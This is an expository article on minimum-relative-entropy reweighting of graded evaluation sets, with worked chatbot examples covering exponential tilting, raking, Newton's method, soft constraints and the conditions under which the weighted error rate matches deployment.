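# Minimum-relative-entropy reweighting of evaluation sets: estimating an AI system's error rate under a specified change in its inputs

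## What can a reweighted evaluation set tell us?

Minimum-relative-entropy reweighting is a statistical method for estimating how often an AI system would make mistakes on a mix of inputs that differs from the mix in its tests. It gives some already graded test items more weight and others less, so that the weighted set matches a few stated facts about the new mix. Many sets of weights would do this, and the method uses the one that changes the original mix least, as measured by relative entropy. The estimate is the weighted share of mistakes, and computing it doesn't require running the system again or grading anything new.

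Suppose a company has tested a chatbot on 1,000 prompts, most of them short and in English, and graded its answers. These graded prompts are the evaluation set, and the error rate is the share the chatbot got wrong.

| Kind of prompt | Items | Errors | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, English | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| Long, English | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| Short, other language | 100 | 8 | 8% |
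| Long, other language | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 57 | 5.7% |

The conditional error rate is the system's probability of error on a given input or kind of input. Here it varies twentyfold, and the overall error rate is low mostly because the company happened to collect many short English prompts.

Now the company plans to launch in a market where it expects half the prompts to be long and 40% to be in another language. If only the mix of prompts changes and the chance of error on each prompt stays the same, this is an input shift. Machine-learning researchers usually call this "covariate shift". *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) credits that formulation to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

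The company's two expectations are marginals, meaning that each is the share of prompts with one feature, regardless of the other. They are target marginals because they describe the deployment the company is aiming at. The joint distribution would also include how often the features occur together, but the company has no figure for the share of prompts that will be both long and in another language.

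### Converting an old average into a new one

Write P(x) for the share of input x in the mix behind the evaluation set, Q(x) for its share in deployment, and e(x) for the conditional error rate on x. The deployment error rate is the sum of Q(x)e(x) over all inputs. Multiply and divide each term by P(x), and the sum becomes

average of e(x) under Q = average of [Q(x)/P(x)] × e(x) under P.

This is the importance-weighting identity. The right-hand side is an average over the old mix, so the company can estimate it from items it has already graded, provided it knows the density ratio Q(x)/P(x). An input that will be five times as common in deployment counts five times as much. *MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022), a paper on evaluating models under shift, states that dividing by P(x) is valid only if every input that is possible under the new distribution is also possible under the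 old one. In evaluation, this condition is called coverage, and it means that every kind of input found in deployment also occurs in the evaluation set.

The identity is exact, but it requires a ratio that people rarely know. Prompts hardly ever repeat word for word, so nobody can find how common each one is in either mix by counting. One can try to estimate the ratio from a large sample of deployment inputs, though Chen and colleagues point out that such estimates become unstable when the inputs have many dimensions. The chatbot company can't try this because it has no deployment inputs, only two percentages.

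Given those percentages, the share of prompts that are both long and non-English determines the other three shares in the table by subtraction, and therefore the error rate. But those percentages allow any value from 0 to 40% for that share. The deployment error rate would be 8.4% if the share were 0 and 18.0% if it were 40%.

### Why the least-changed mix?

Reweighting is also common in physics. *The Reweighting Principle in Statistical Mechanics* (Romano, 2026) points out that the reweighting formula describes what happens to a distribution once someone has chosen the weights, but not how to choose them. That choice needs a further principle, and the usual one is to change only what the new information requires.

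Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence and written KL(Q||P), measures the change from a distribution P to a distribution Q. It is the average under Q of log(Q/P), measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, positive otherwise, and infinite if any outcome has positive probability under Q but zero probability under P. Swapping Q and P generally changes its value, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense.

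Here are four of the mixes that meet both of the company's target marginals:

| Share both long and non-English | Error rate | Relative entropy from the evaluation mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.4% | 0.96 nats |
| 20% | 13.2% | 0.37 nats |
| 25% | 14.4% | 0.35 nats |
| 40% | 18.0% | 0.62 nats |

The minimum falls at exactly 25%, so the method's estimate is 14.4%, about two and a half times the measured error rate. Each of the 700 short English prompts now counts as half a prompt, and each of the 50 long non-English prompts counts as five.

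What has the method kept? In the evaluation set, the odds that a prompt is long are 150 to 700 in English and 50 to 100 in other languages, which makes the second odds two and a third times the first. In the reweighted set prompts of both sorts are much more often long, but the odds still stand in that same ratio. The target marginals contain no information about how length and language go together, so the method carries the old association over. (Had the company supposed that length and language would be unrelated in the new market, it would have got the 20% row.)

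The 14.4% estimate assumes that the new market resembles the old one in every respect the company didn't mention. Without this assumption, the marginals and the conditional error rates in the first table establish only that the error rate is between 8.4% and 18.0%. The assumption is a reasonable default, but if it is wrong, a larger evaluation set won't correct the estimate.

Minimising relative entropy also helps to limit noise. When the original items all count equally, it keeps the weights as even as the constraints allow, so the estimate depends less on chance results from a few heavily weighted items. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) stress this advantage in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, a method for estimating model performance in a new setting.

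### Where the idea comes from

The procedure dates from the 1940 US census, as Fienberg recounts in *Deming, W. Edwards*, a short biography of the American statistician. The Census Bureau put some questions to only a sample of people, and it wanted the sample's tables to agree with totals it already had for the whole population. Deming and Frederick Stephan, working on this problem at the Bureau, set out to minimise a weighted sum of squared differences between the adjusted and original counts. Solving the equations was daunting with the tools of the time, so they proposed a shortcut: scale the rows of the table to the right totals, then the columns, then the rows again, and continue until the numbers settle. The Bureau adopted the shortcut under the name "raking".

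Stephan noticed by 1942 that raking does not give the least-squares answer. Later work established that it gives the table with the smallest relative entropy to the original.

According to *Contingency tables with prescribed marginals*, the squared-difference criterion and the relative entropy that Ireland and Kullback minimised in 1968 are asymptotically equivalent. This is reassuring for a census, where a growing sample approaches the population totals and the adjustments shrink. It is less reassuring for a real shift, because the target stays far from the evaluation set however many items one adds. In the chatbot example, the least-squares criterion would put about 19% of prompts in the long non-English group and estimate an error rate of 12.9%, against 14.4% for relative entropy. Which reweighting counts as "least changed" therefore depends somewhat on the criterion, and the dependence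 grows with the size of the shift.

Solomon Kullback turned the minimisation of relative entropy into a general principle of estimation. *The Information in Contingency Tables* (Kullback, 1974) calls it minimum discrimination information. The estimate is the distribution with the smallest relative entropy to a reference distribution among all those that satisfy the given restraints. Kullback used the principle partly to smooth noisy tables, but also covered restraints that come from outside the data, as hypotheses about the population, and noted that the resulting estimates preserve whatever properties of the observed table the hypothesis does not change. Estimating what an AI system's error rate would be if half the prompts were long is a very similar problem.

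Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, treated relative entropy as analogous to squared distance, so that finding the least-changed distribution resembles dropping a perpendicular from a point onto a plane. The result, called the I-projection, is the distribution that meets the constraints and has the smallest relative entropy to the original one. If an I-projection exists, it is unique as long as any mixture of two distributions that meet the constraints also meets them. This is always true of constraints that fix averages or shares. Csiszar also proved that a generalised form of raking converges to the I-projection when the number of categories is finite.

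Other fields have used this procedure under other names. In *An iterative procedure for statistical calibration*, Shi and Estep (2026) list the RAS method for balancing input–output tables in economics and the Sinkhorn algorithm in optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. In survey statistics, Deville and Särndal treated raking in 1992 as one of a family of calibration estimators. These estimators keep the weights as close as possible to the survey's original ones, by a distance the statistician chooses, while reproducing known population totals. In 2012, the political scientist Jens Hainmueller introduced the relative-entropy version to causal inference as "entropy balancing", which reweights an untreated comparison group until its averages match those of the treated group.

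Survey reweighting carries over easily to AI evaluation, with graded test items in place of respondents, errors in place of answers, and the deployment mix in place of the population. Chen and colleagues say they borrowed from polling and epidemiology, where adjusting a sample before trusting its average is routine, and they criticize model evaluators for seldom using what they know about how the inputs will change. In MANDOLINE, the user writes yes-or-no tests for the features expected to shift, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not", and the weights depend on those tests instead of the raw text. Functions like these are constraint features. Minimum-relative-entropy reweighting makes their weighted averages equal the targets, and the resulting weights are an exponential tilt in those features.

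### Estimating, supposing and searching

People use reweighted evaluation sets for three purposes, which call for different readings of the result.

One use is to estimate the error rate at a known deployment site, where the evaluator has real inputs but no verdicts yet. Amoukou and colleagues give medical diagnosis and credit scoring as examples, since it may take a long time to learn whether a prediction was correct. The evaluator can measure the targets from the site's inputs and match many features at once. The site also has an actual error rate, so anyone can check the estimate when the verdicts arrive.

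Another use is to ask what would happen under a supposed shift, even if there is no deployment data, as with the chatbot company. Amoukou and colleagues describe earlier work by Bachoc and colleagues (2023) that used the I-projection to ask how a model's predictions would change if the average of some feature rose, or if two features became more strongly correlated. Reweighting can also help diagnose a known drop in performance. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides such a drop among its possible causes by reweighting data to simulate performance under candidate distributions in which only some parts of the data-generating process have changed. The answer to a "what if" question is conditional, and only as interesting as the supposition. The 14.4% estimate applies if half the prompts are long, and is not evidence that they will be.

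The remaining purpose is to search for the worst shift. The evaluator limits how far the mix may move, without specifying target marginals, and looks for the permitted mix with the highest error rate. Relative entropy was previously the quantity to minimise, but here the evaluator has to choose a limit for it. The company's supposed shift has a relative entropy of 0.35 nats. Among all mixes of the four kinds of prompt within that limit, the worst has an error rate of about 15.4%. The launch the company has in mind is therefore nearly as bad as any shift of its size could be, at least as far as length and language go.

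### What has to hold

The weighted error rate is right only if the constraint features capture the changes in the inputs that affect errors. Amoukou and colleagues show with a small example how matching an average can fail. One distribution puts half its probability at −1 and half at +1; another puts half at −2 and half at +2. Both satisfy a constraint that the average be zero, but a system that errs only on inputs near +2 would fail on half the cases in the second distribution and none in the first. Kimura and Hino note that matching a finite number of averages may not recover the true density ratio even with unlimited samples. In the chatbot example, the prompts within a row of the table may change in ways the weights don't correct for. If the long English prompts in the evaluation set are chat transcripts and those in the new market are contracts, the 10% error rate for that row will not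 carry over, even though the chance of error on each individual prompt is the same.

The conditional error rate must also stay the same for each input, because reweighting changes how much each old verdict counts, not the verdicts themselves. If the company updates the model before launch, or if users in the new market judge answers by a stricter standard, the old verdicts reflect a different model or standard. Corrupted inputs can also violate this condition. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that research on estimating performance without labels has mostly relied on strong assumptions about the source of a change, and examines the case where the population changes and data quality declines at the same time.

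The evaluation set must also cover the kinds of input expected after the change. An input that never occurs in the set gets no weight, whatever the targets, and Chen and colleagues point out that the importance-weighting identity then no longer holds. The two-feature table may not reveal this problem. Suppose the 150 non-English items are all in Spanish and French, and the new market is Thailand. The company can still meet its target of 40% non-English prompts exactly, but the non-English part of its estimate will be based only on Spanish and French.

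## How are the weights computed?

An evaluation set of 1,000 items needs 1,000 weights, but finding them takes a search over only a few numbers, one for each constraint feature. A second chatbot, with rounder figures than the first, makes the steps easy to check by hand. Its evaluation set also holds 1,000 graded prompts:

| Kind of prompt | Items | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short, English | 600 | 2% |
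| Long, English | 200 | 5% |
| Short, other language | 150 | 8% |
| Long, other language | 50 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 4.9% |

Its makers expect that in deployment half the prompts will be long and half will be in a language other than English.

### The minimisation problem

Each item i, from 1 to n, has a list of constraint features φ(x_i). Here the list is a pair of numbers. The first is 1 if the prompt is long and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the prompt is non-English and 0 otherwise, so a long English prompt has the features (1, 0). The target t is (0.5, 0.5). Each item also has a weight w_i, scaled so that the weights average 1. In the original set every weight is 1.

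With this scaling, the relative entropy of the reweighted set from the original one is the average of w_i log w_i. The task is therefore to

minimise (1/n) Σ w_i log w_i

subject to (1/n) Σ w_i φ(x_i) = t and (1/n) Σ w_i = 1.

Every target has to be an average of some feature, but many other statistics can be written in terms of averages. A share is the average of a zero-or-one feature. Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interpretability*, set the variance of a feature by fixing the average of the feature and the average of its square. They set the covariance of two features by also fixing the average of their product. Fuller, Bertolini and colleagues (2026), in *FRESH*, a method for making simulated patients agree with published trial results, turn medians and other quantiles into shares. For example, "the median prompt has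 800 tokens" becomes "half the prompts have at most 800 tokens". *FRESH* treats figures for subgroups similarly. If half of all prompts are long and 30% of the long ones contain code, then 15% of all prompts are long and contain code.

### Why the weights are exponential

Lagrange's method deals with constraints by attaching a number, the multiplier, to each one and folding them all into a single expression:

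(1/n) Σ w_i log w_i − ξ·[(1/n) Σ w_i φ(x_i) − t] − α[(1/n) Σ w_i − 1].

Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the list of multipliers for the features, α is the multiplier that keeps the average weight at 1, and the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add them up". At the minimum, a tiny change in any one weight makes no difference to the expression, so its derivative with respect to each w_i is zero. Multiplied by n, this condition reads

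log w_i + 1 − ξ·φ(x_i) − α = 0.

Solving for w_i gives exp(ξ·φ(x_i)) times a constant, and the requirement that the weights average 1 settles the constant:

w_i = exp(ξ·φ(x_i)) / Z(ξ), where Z(ξ) = (1/n) Σ exp(ξ·φ(x_i)).

This formula is called the exponential tilt. Exponentials are always positive, so no item can receive a negative weight, as *Balancing Approach for Causal Inference at Scale* (2023) points out in deriving the same formula for comparison groups. A squared-difference criterion does not itself rule out negative weights. *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* (2019) reports that it leads to weights that are linear in the features, with a cut-off at zero.

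The formula does not use the verdicts on the items, so an evaluator can fix the weights before grading anything and use the same weights for every system that has run on the same evaluation set.

With zero-or-one features the tilt is a matter of multiplication. Being long multiplies an item's weight by one factor, being in another language multiplies it by another, and a long non-English prompt gets both. In the example the right factors turn out to be 3 and 4, so the multipliers are log 3 ≈ 1.10 and log 4 ≈ 1.39. Before scaling, the four kinds of prompt have weights of 1, 3, 4 and 12. These average 2.4 over the 1,000 items, and dividing by 2.4 gives the final weights:

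| Kind of prompt | Weight per item | Old share | New share | Contribution to error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, English | 0.42 | 60% | 25% | 0.50 points |
| Long, English | 1.25 | 20% | 25% | 1.25 points |
| Short, other language | 1.67 | 15% | 25% | 2.00 points |
| Long, other language | 5.00 | 5% | 25% | 7.50 points |

The weights meet both targets, and the estimated error rate is 11.25%, compared with 4.9% in the original set. Two thirds of the estimate comes from the 15 errors the chatbot made on long non-English prompts, which limits the estimate's precision.

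A zero derivative doesn't by itself prove that the tilt is the minimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that needs no calculus. Let P be the original mix, Q the tilt that meets the targets, and R any other mix that meets them. The logarithm of Q/P equals ξ·φ minus the constant log Z, so its average depends only on the average features. Those are the same under R as under Q. Splitting log(R/P) into log(R/Q) plus log(Q/P) and averaging under R then gives

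KL(R||P) = KL(R||Q) + KL(Q||P).

KL(R||Q) is positive unless R and Q are identical, so every other mix with the same two marginals as the tilt is further from the original mix. Suppose, for instance, that 30% of prompts were both long and non-English, with those marginals held fixed. The relative entropy of that mix from the original is 0.387 nats, which is the tilt's 0.367 plus 0.020 for the distance between the two. Its error rate would be 12.2%. A mix can thus be almost as close to the original as the tilt is and still have an error rate that differs from the tilt's by a percentage point.

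### Finding the multipliers

The factors 3 and 4 came out of nowhere above. To find them, one minimises a function of the multipliers alone, known as the dual:

H(ξ) = log Z(ξ) − ξ·t.

Theorem 2.1 of Bachoc and colleagues justifies this step. It assumes that t is a weighted average of the observed feature lists with every weight positive, and that the covariance matrix of the features is invertible. H is then strictly convex (bowl-shaped) with a single lowest point, and the tilt at that point is the unique I-projection. Ordinary optimisation software can find this point because the multipliers, unlike the weights, can take any values.

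The slope of H has a simple meaning. Its gradient is the weighted average of the features minus the target:

gradient of H = (1/n) Σ w_i φ(x_i) − t.

At the minimum, the gradient is zero, which means the weighted averages equal the targets. If the weighted set has too few long prompts, the gradient's entry for length is negative, and the search should raise the multiplier for length. The matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian, is the covariance matrix of the features in the weighted set. It gives the rate at which each weighted average changes with each multiplier.

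Newton's method uses both. It treats H as if its curvature were constant and jumps to where the bottom would then be:

new ξ = old ξ − (Hessian)⁻¹ × gradient.

Start with both multipliers at zero, so that all the weights are 1. The weighted shares are 25% long and 20% non-English, and the gradient is (−0.25, −0.30). The variances of the two features are 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. Their covariance is zero, because in this evaluation set long prompts are equally common in English and in other languages. The first step therefore sets the multipliers to 0.25/0.1875 = 1.33 and 0.30/0.16 = 1.88. The search goes on like this:

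| Newton steps | Multiplier, long | Multiplier, non-English | Share long | Share non-English | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0% | 20.0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.333 | 1.875 | 55.8% | 62.0% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 1.096 | 1.367 | 49.9% | 49.5% | 11.2% |
| 3 | 1.099 | 1.386 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 11.25% |

*Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) proves that when the targets are close to the original averages, the multipliers are approximately the inverse covariance matrix times the gap between the two. This is Newton's first step from zero, so one step is nearly enough for small shifts. Here the gap is large, and the step overshoots because the variance of a zero-or-one feature grows as its share approaches one half.

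Overshooting can be much worse when the feature is rare. If 1% of items have the feature and the target is 50%, the first full step sets the multiplier to about 49, when the right value is 4.6. Nearly all the weight then sits on items with the feature, so the feature's variance is close to zero and the next step is enormous. Practical programs therefore shorten the steps when needed. The Stata and R packages for entropy balancing use the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which shortens steps by adding to the diagonal of the Hessian. *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* reports that the method converges from any starting point when the targets are attainable.

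The Hessian, which is the covariance matrix of the features, cannot be inverted when features are redundant. This happens if an evaluator enters both "long" and "short" as features, since the two always add up to 1. The best weights are still unique, but infinitely many sets of multipliers produce them. Fuller and colleagues advise leaving out one category from each complete set. The matrix also cannot be inverted when there are more features than items. *How Balanced Should Causal Covariates Be?* (2025) notes that a method using only gradients easily avoids this problem, but treats the failure as an early sign that balancing works poorly with very many features.

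Computing the weights takes little computation. Each evaluation of H takes time proportional to the number of items and does not require running the AI system. On an ordinary laptop, Bachoc and colleagues computed 21 shifts for each of 10 features on a million observations in 86 seconds.

The search also yields the minimum relative entropy, which is the negative of the lowest value of H. In the example, this is 0.5 × log 3 + 0.5 × log 4 − log 2.4 = 0.37 nats. Each multiplier, as Fuller and colleagues explain, is the rate at which the minimum relative entropy rises as its target rises. Raising the non-English target from 50% to 51% would add about 0.014 nats, or 1.39 × 0.01. A target with an unusually large multiplier is worth checking, but comparing multipliers takes some care because each depends on the units of its feature and on which other targets are in force. A multiplier of zero means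 that a target adds nothing given the others, even if the original set doesn't meet it.

### When no weights can meet the targets

The target for a feature's weighted average must lie strictly between the smallest and largest values of that feature in the evaluation set. If there are targets for several features, a single set of weights must also be able to meet them all. Suppose the evaluator wants half the prompts to be longer than 1,000 tokens and the average length to be 400 tokens. Each target may be easy to meet alone, but they can't be met together, because the long prompts by themselves would bring the average above 500.

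The assumption in Theorem 2.1 is the general form of this requirement. Treat each item as a point whose coordinates are its features. The convex hull of these points is the shape enclosed by a skin stretched tightly around them. Any target strictly inside the hull is a weighted average of the points with every weight positive. In the running example the points are the corners of a square, so any two shares strictly between 0 and 100% are attainable.

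If the evaluator asks for 100% long prompts, the target lies on the boundary of the achievable averages, and no finite multiplier for length minimises H. As the multiplier grows, H keeps falling and the weights of the short prompts shrink towards zero without reaching it. The I-projection still exists. It gives the short prompts zero weight and the long ones equal weight, at a relative entropy of log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. Fuller and colleagues handle such targets by removing the excluded items first and then solving for the remaining targets, and an evaluator can do the same.

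The I-projection gives an item zero weight only when the targets force it to. *An iterated I-projection procedure for solving the generalized minimum information checkerboard copula problem* (Kojadinovic and Martini, 2025) states the general result for tables. If any mix that meets the targets and uses only cells found in the original table gives a cell some weight, the I-projection also gives that cell some weight.

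If the targets lie outside the convex hull of the items' values, no set of weights can meet them, and H falls without limit. A program that stops after a fixed number of steps may still return weights, with almost all the weight on a few extreme items. Comparing the weighted averages with the targets before looking at the error rate guards against this. Fuller and colleagues dropped two published survival figures because they lay outside the range of their simulator.

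Meeting the targets still doesn't establish coverage, as the Spanish and French prompts for the Thai launch showed.

### Raking reaches the same weights

Raking, the census shortcut, computes the weights without multipliers or a Hessian. The four groups contain 600 short English prompts, 200 long English prompts, 150 short prompts in other languages and 50 long prompts in other languages. Raking first adjusts for length by scaling the long prompts from 250 up to 500 and the short ones from 750 down to 500, which changes the groups to 400, 400, 100 and 100. It then adjusts for language by scaling the English prompts from 800 down to 500 and the others from 200 up to 500. Every group is now 250, which is the I-projection.

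Each of these scalings is also an I-projection. Kojadinovic and Martini show that the way to give a table one new marginal with the least change is to multiply every cell by the ratio of the target share to the current share. Correcting one marginal usually disturbs another, so the procedure cycles through the marginals repeatedly. Csiszar's convergence theorem applies if some mix meets all the constraints without using cells missing from the original table.

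One cycle is enough here only because length and language are unrelated in this evaluation set. In the first chatbot's set, long prompts were more common in other languages, so correcting the language shares changes the share of long prompts. If each cycle corrects length first and language second, long prompts make up 54.4% of the weighted set after one cycle, instead of the target 50%. Their share is 50.2% after two cycles and 50.0% after three.

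Raking and Newton's method agree because both solve the dual problem. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (2020) proves that raking solves it one block of multipliers at a time. When raking corrects the lengths, it finds the best multiplier for length while keeping the language multiplier fixed. Newton's method adjusts all the multipliers together and uses the covariances between features, so it tends to need fewer rounds when features are strongly related.

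Shi and Estep prove that the relative entropies of the separate steps add up to the total. In the running example, correcting the lengths has a relative entropy of 0.144 nats and correcting the languages 0.223, for a total of 0.367. When features are related, the split depends on which one is corrected first, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much each feature contributes to the shift.

Proving that raking converges was harder than carrying it out. According to *On the Iterative Proportional Fitting procedure*, Ireland and Kullback found that Brown's 1959 proof lacked rigour and supplied their own in 1968, but Csiszar judged that proof incomplete in 1975.

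Raking can also work on individual records, without a complete table of cells. *Maximum Entropy Relaxation of Multi-Way Cardinality Constraints for Synthetic Population Generation* (2026) gives each record its own weight. The program cycles through the constraints 1,000 times, rescaling the weights of the records that match each one. This works directly for categories. For a numerical target such as average length, Kojadinovic and Martini use a related procedure, generalised iterative scaling. It first rewrites the features as non-negative numbers that add up to 1 for every cell. It then multiplies each cell's weight by the ratio of target to current average for every feature, with each ratio raised to the power of that feature's value in the cell.

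### Knowing every cell: post-stratification

Suppose the chatbot's makers learn that 30% of the new prompts will be both long and non-English. Together with the two marginals, this determines all four shares: 30% short English, 20% long English, 20% short non-English and 30% long non-English. The constraint features are now the cells, so the weights can be computed directly, without a search. Each item's weight is its cell's target share divided by the observed share, which gives 0.5, 1, 1.33 and 6, in the same order. The estimated error rate is 12.2%.

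When the target share of every cell is specified, the I-projection is what survey statisticians call post-stratification. Minimizing relative entropy then adds only the requirement that items within a cell get equal weights. The estimated error rate is the sum, over all cells, of each cell's target share times its measured error rate.

The drawback of specifying a share for every cell is that it requires so much information. Ten yes-or-no features have ten marginals but 1,024 cells, and few evaluators can give a credible share for each cell or fill each with graded items. Raking needs only the ten marginals. It keeps the associations between features from the original evaluation set, which is why it gives an error rate of 11.25% here instead of 12.2%. The marginals alone are consistent with any error rate from 6.5% to 16%.

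### Taking targets from an unlabelled sample

Chen and colleagues find MANDOLINE's weights by extending the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP). KLIEP instead starts from the assumption that the density ratio between deployment and the evaluation set is an exponential tilt, and finds the tilt that brings the evaluation mix closest to the real deployment mix.

KLIEP measures closeness by relative entropy with the arguments in the other order, KL(deployment||tilt), and the deployment mix is unknown. That turns out not to matter. The logarithm of the tilt involves only ξ·φ and log Z, so minimising this relative entropy is the same as maximising

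(average of ξ·φ in deployment) − log Z(ξ).

This is the dual with its sign reversed and the target t set to the features' average values in deployment. An unlabelled sample of deployment inputs is enough to estimate those averages. Given the same features and averages, KLIEP and minimum-relative-entropy reweighting produce identical weights.

The weights therefore give the mix that has the right averages with the least change to the evaluation set. They also give the exponential tilt closest to the true deployment mix, though even that tilt may be a poor match if deployment differs in ways that no tilt in the chosen features can reproduce.

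MANDOLINE lets the user declare that certain yes-or-no tests depend on each other, then matches how those pairs occur together as well as each test's own share. The user can also supply a small correction table showing how often each test is wrong, and the method adjusts for the mistakes. If the user declares every test perfectly accurate, the calculation reduces to ordinary KLIEP with a log-linear ratio. Chen and colleagues also split the graded data, using one part to find the weights and the other to estimate performance.

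Averages from a sample are estimates. With 400 unlabelled prompts, a share near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. In the running example, an error of that size in the non-English share would change the estimated error rate by about 0.4 percentage points. An evaluator who forces the weights to match such an average exactly is treating it as more precise than it is.

### Soft constraints

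Targets from different sources may also contradict each other. If one market survey puts the non-English share at 50% and another at 40%, no set of weights can match both. Williams and Savitsky (2019), in *Optimization of Survey Weights under a Large Number of Conflicting Constraints*, describe the same difficulty at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, where it arises, for example, when population figures exist for a combination of categories that never occurs in the sample. Their method selects which constraints to keep and helps diagnose why no set of weights can satisfy them all.

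A soft constraint replaces the demand for an exact match with a penalty for missing. FRESH allows some targets to be hard and others soft in the same problem. Its authors minimise

relative entropy + ½ Σ ρ_j (achieved average_j − target_j)²,

where the sum runs over the soft targets and the positive number ρ_j sets how seriously to take target j. A very large ρ_j makes the constraint effectively hard, and a ρ_j near zero removes it. The solution is still an exponential tilt. The multiplier of a soft target equals ρ_j times the amount by which the weighted average falls short of the target. In the dual, each soft target adds a term ξ_j²/(2ρ_j), which discourages large multipliers. Thanks to this term, soft targets always have finite multipliers, even when they are unattainable or contradictory, provided that the hard ones are attainable.

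Machine-learning researchers call the use of such penalty terms regularisation. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, give a unified account in which relaxing the constraints and regularising the dual are two descriptions of the same problem. For instance, penalising the absolute values of the multipliers corresponds to letting each average fall anywhere within a fixed margin of its target.

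The estimate depends on the choice of ρ. If the length target stays hard at 50% and both surveys' figures are soft, setting ρ = 100 for each survey makes 44.4% of the weighted prompts non-English, close to the midpoint of the surveys, and gives an estimated error rate of 10.4%. Setting ρ = 10 lowers the share to 40.1% and the estimate to 9.7%. The share falls because the weaker penalty lets the weighted set stay closer to the evaluation set, where 20% of prompts are non-English, so the drop is not evidence for the lower survey.

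When the supposed shift makes the inputs harder, softening a target in this way usually lowers the estimated error rate, so it isn't a cautious choice. To see how much the disagreement between the surveys matters, an evaluator can instead compute the hard projection for each survey and report both results, 11.25% and 9.7%.

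## When does the weighted error rate equal the deployment error rate?

The weights in the running example meet both targets exactly and give an estimated error rate of 11.25%. The chatbot's real error rate in deployment may still be quite different, even if its makers have graded so many prompts that chance plays no part. Write P for the mix of prompts in the evaluation set, Q for the mix in deployment, and Q* for the I-projection, which stands in for the unknown Q. Let e(x) be the conditional error rate on prompt x during testing and e′(x) the conditional error rate on the same prompt in deployment. The deployment error rate minus the weighted error rate is then the sum of three terms:

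| Term | Summed over | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Σ [Q(x) − Q*(x)] e(x) | kinds of prompt in the evaluation set | a wrong guess at the joint distribution |
| Σ Q(x) [e′(x) − e(x)] | kinds of prompt in the evaluation set | a changed conditional error rate |
| Σ Q(x) e′(x) | kinds of prompt missing from it | missing inputs |

Coverage makes the last term zero, and everything below assumes coverage.

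Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop in accuracy along similar lines, into the parts due to hard inputs becoming more common, a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, and inputs that were rare or absent before. Their method uses labels from the new setting to explain an already measured drop. An evaluator who has only target marginals can't calculate the terms in the table, but can work out when they are zero and how large they might be.

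### Shifts that are themselves tilts

If the conditional error rates stay the same and the targets are the true deployment averages, the estimate is exact whenever Q is an exponential tilt of P in the constraint features. The I-projection Q* is the only such tilt that meets the targets, and Q meets them, so Q* equals Q. The proof doesn't depend on e(x), so the same weights give the right error rate for every system.

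The example's weights, with factors of 3 for length, 4 for language and 12 for both, are right if the real shift multiplies the shares of prompts in the same way. If users in the new market translate long documents especially often, the share of long non-English prompts will grow by more than a factor of 12, and the weights will be wrong. The makers could correct this by adding "long and non-English" as a third constraint feature, but they would need a target for it.

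Chu, Lu and Yang (2022), in *Targeted Optimal Treatment Regime Learning Using Summary Statistics*, reweight patient records to choose treatments for a population they know only through summary statistics. They point out that the tilt condition is equivalent to a logistic regression on the two populations pooled together, in which the log-odds that a person comes from the target population are a linear function of the constraint features. When this condition is false, the weights describe a different population with the same feature averages as the target, which they call a pseudo population.

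Other criteria for the "least change" come with other assumptions about the shift. Empirical likelihood, for example, minimises KL(P||Q*) instead of KL(Q*||P). Here is what three criteria give for the running example:

| Criterion | Form of Q*(x)/P(x) | Share both long and non-English | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | linear in the features | 17.5% | 9.8% |
| Relative entropy | exponential of a linear function | 25% | 11.25% |
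| Empirical likelihood | one divided by a linear function | 32.5% | 12.7% |

All three mixes meet both targets, so we can't tell from the targets which is right. Little and Wu (1991), in *Models for Contingency Tables with Known Margins*, compared raking with three alternatives for cases where the sampled and target populations differ. According to *Bayes-raking* (2019), Little and Wu later matched each of four distance functions with a model of how the sample relates to the population, under which minimizing that distance gives the maximum-likelihood estimate. Choosing relative entropy therefore means assuming that the shift is multiplicative.

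Chu and colleagues tested relative entropy and empirical likelihood in simulations. In one scenario, only the share of a single yes-or-no variable changed, from 50% to 80%, and both criteria recovered the target population. In two other scenarios, the relationships among the variables also changed, and neither criterion recovered it. The reweighted data still led to better treatment rules for the target population than the unweighted data.

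### Error rates that add up

The estimate is also exact for any shift if the conditional error rate is linear in the constraint features, meaning e(x) = a + b·φ(x) for some constants a and b. Its average over the deployment mix is a + b·t, where t is the average of φ in deployment. Its average over the weighted set is also a + b·t, because the weights make the average of φ equal to t. The same holds for any other weights that meet the targets.

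In the running example, linearity would mean that the effects of length and language on the error rate add up. Short English prompts have an error rate of 2%. The rate is 3 percentage points higher for long English prompts and 6 points higher for short non-English prompts, so linearity would give long non-English prompts an error rate of 11%. Their measured rate is 30%, 19 points higher.

An evaluator can check this condition without deployment data, because the evaluation set contains the error rates for all four kinds of prompt. The smallest group limits the precision of the check. With 50 long non-English items, the excess of 19 points has a standard error of about 7. The condition can also hold for one system and fail for another, so the weights that give a wrong estimate for the first chatbot would give an exact one for a second chatbot if the effects of length and language on its error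 rate were additive.

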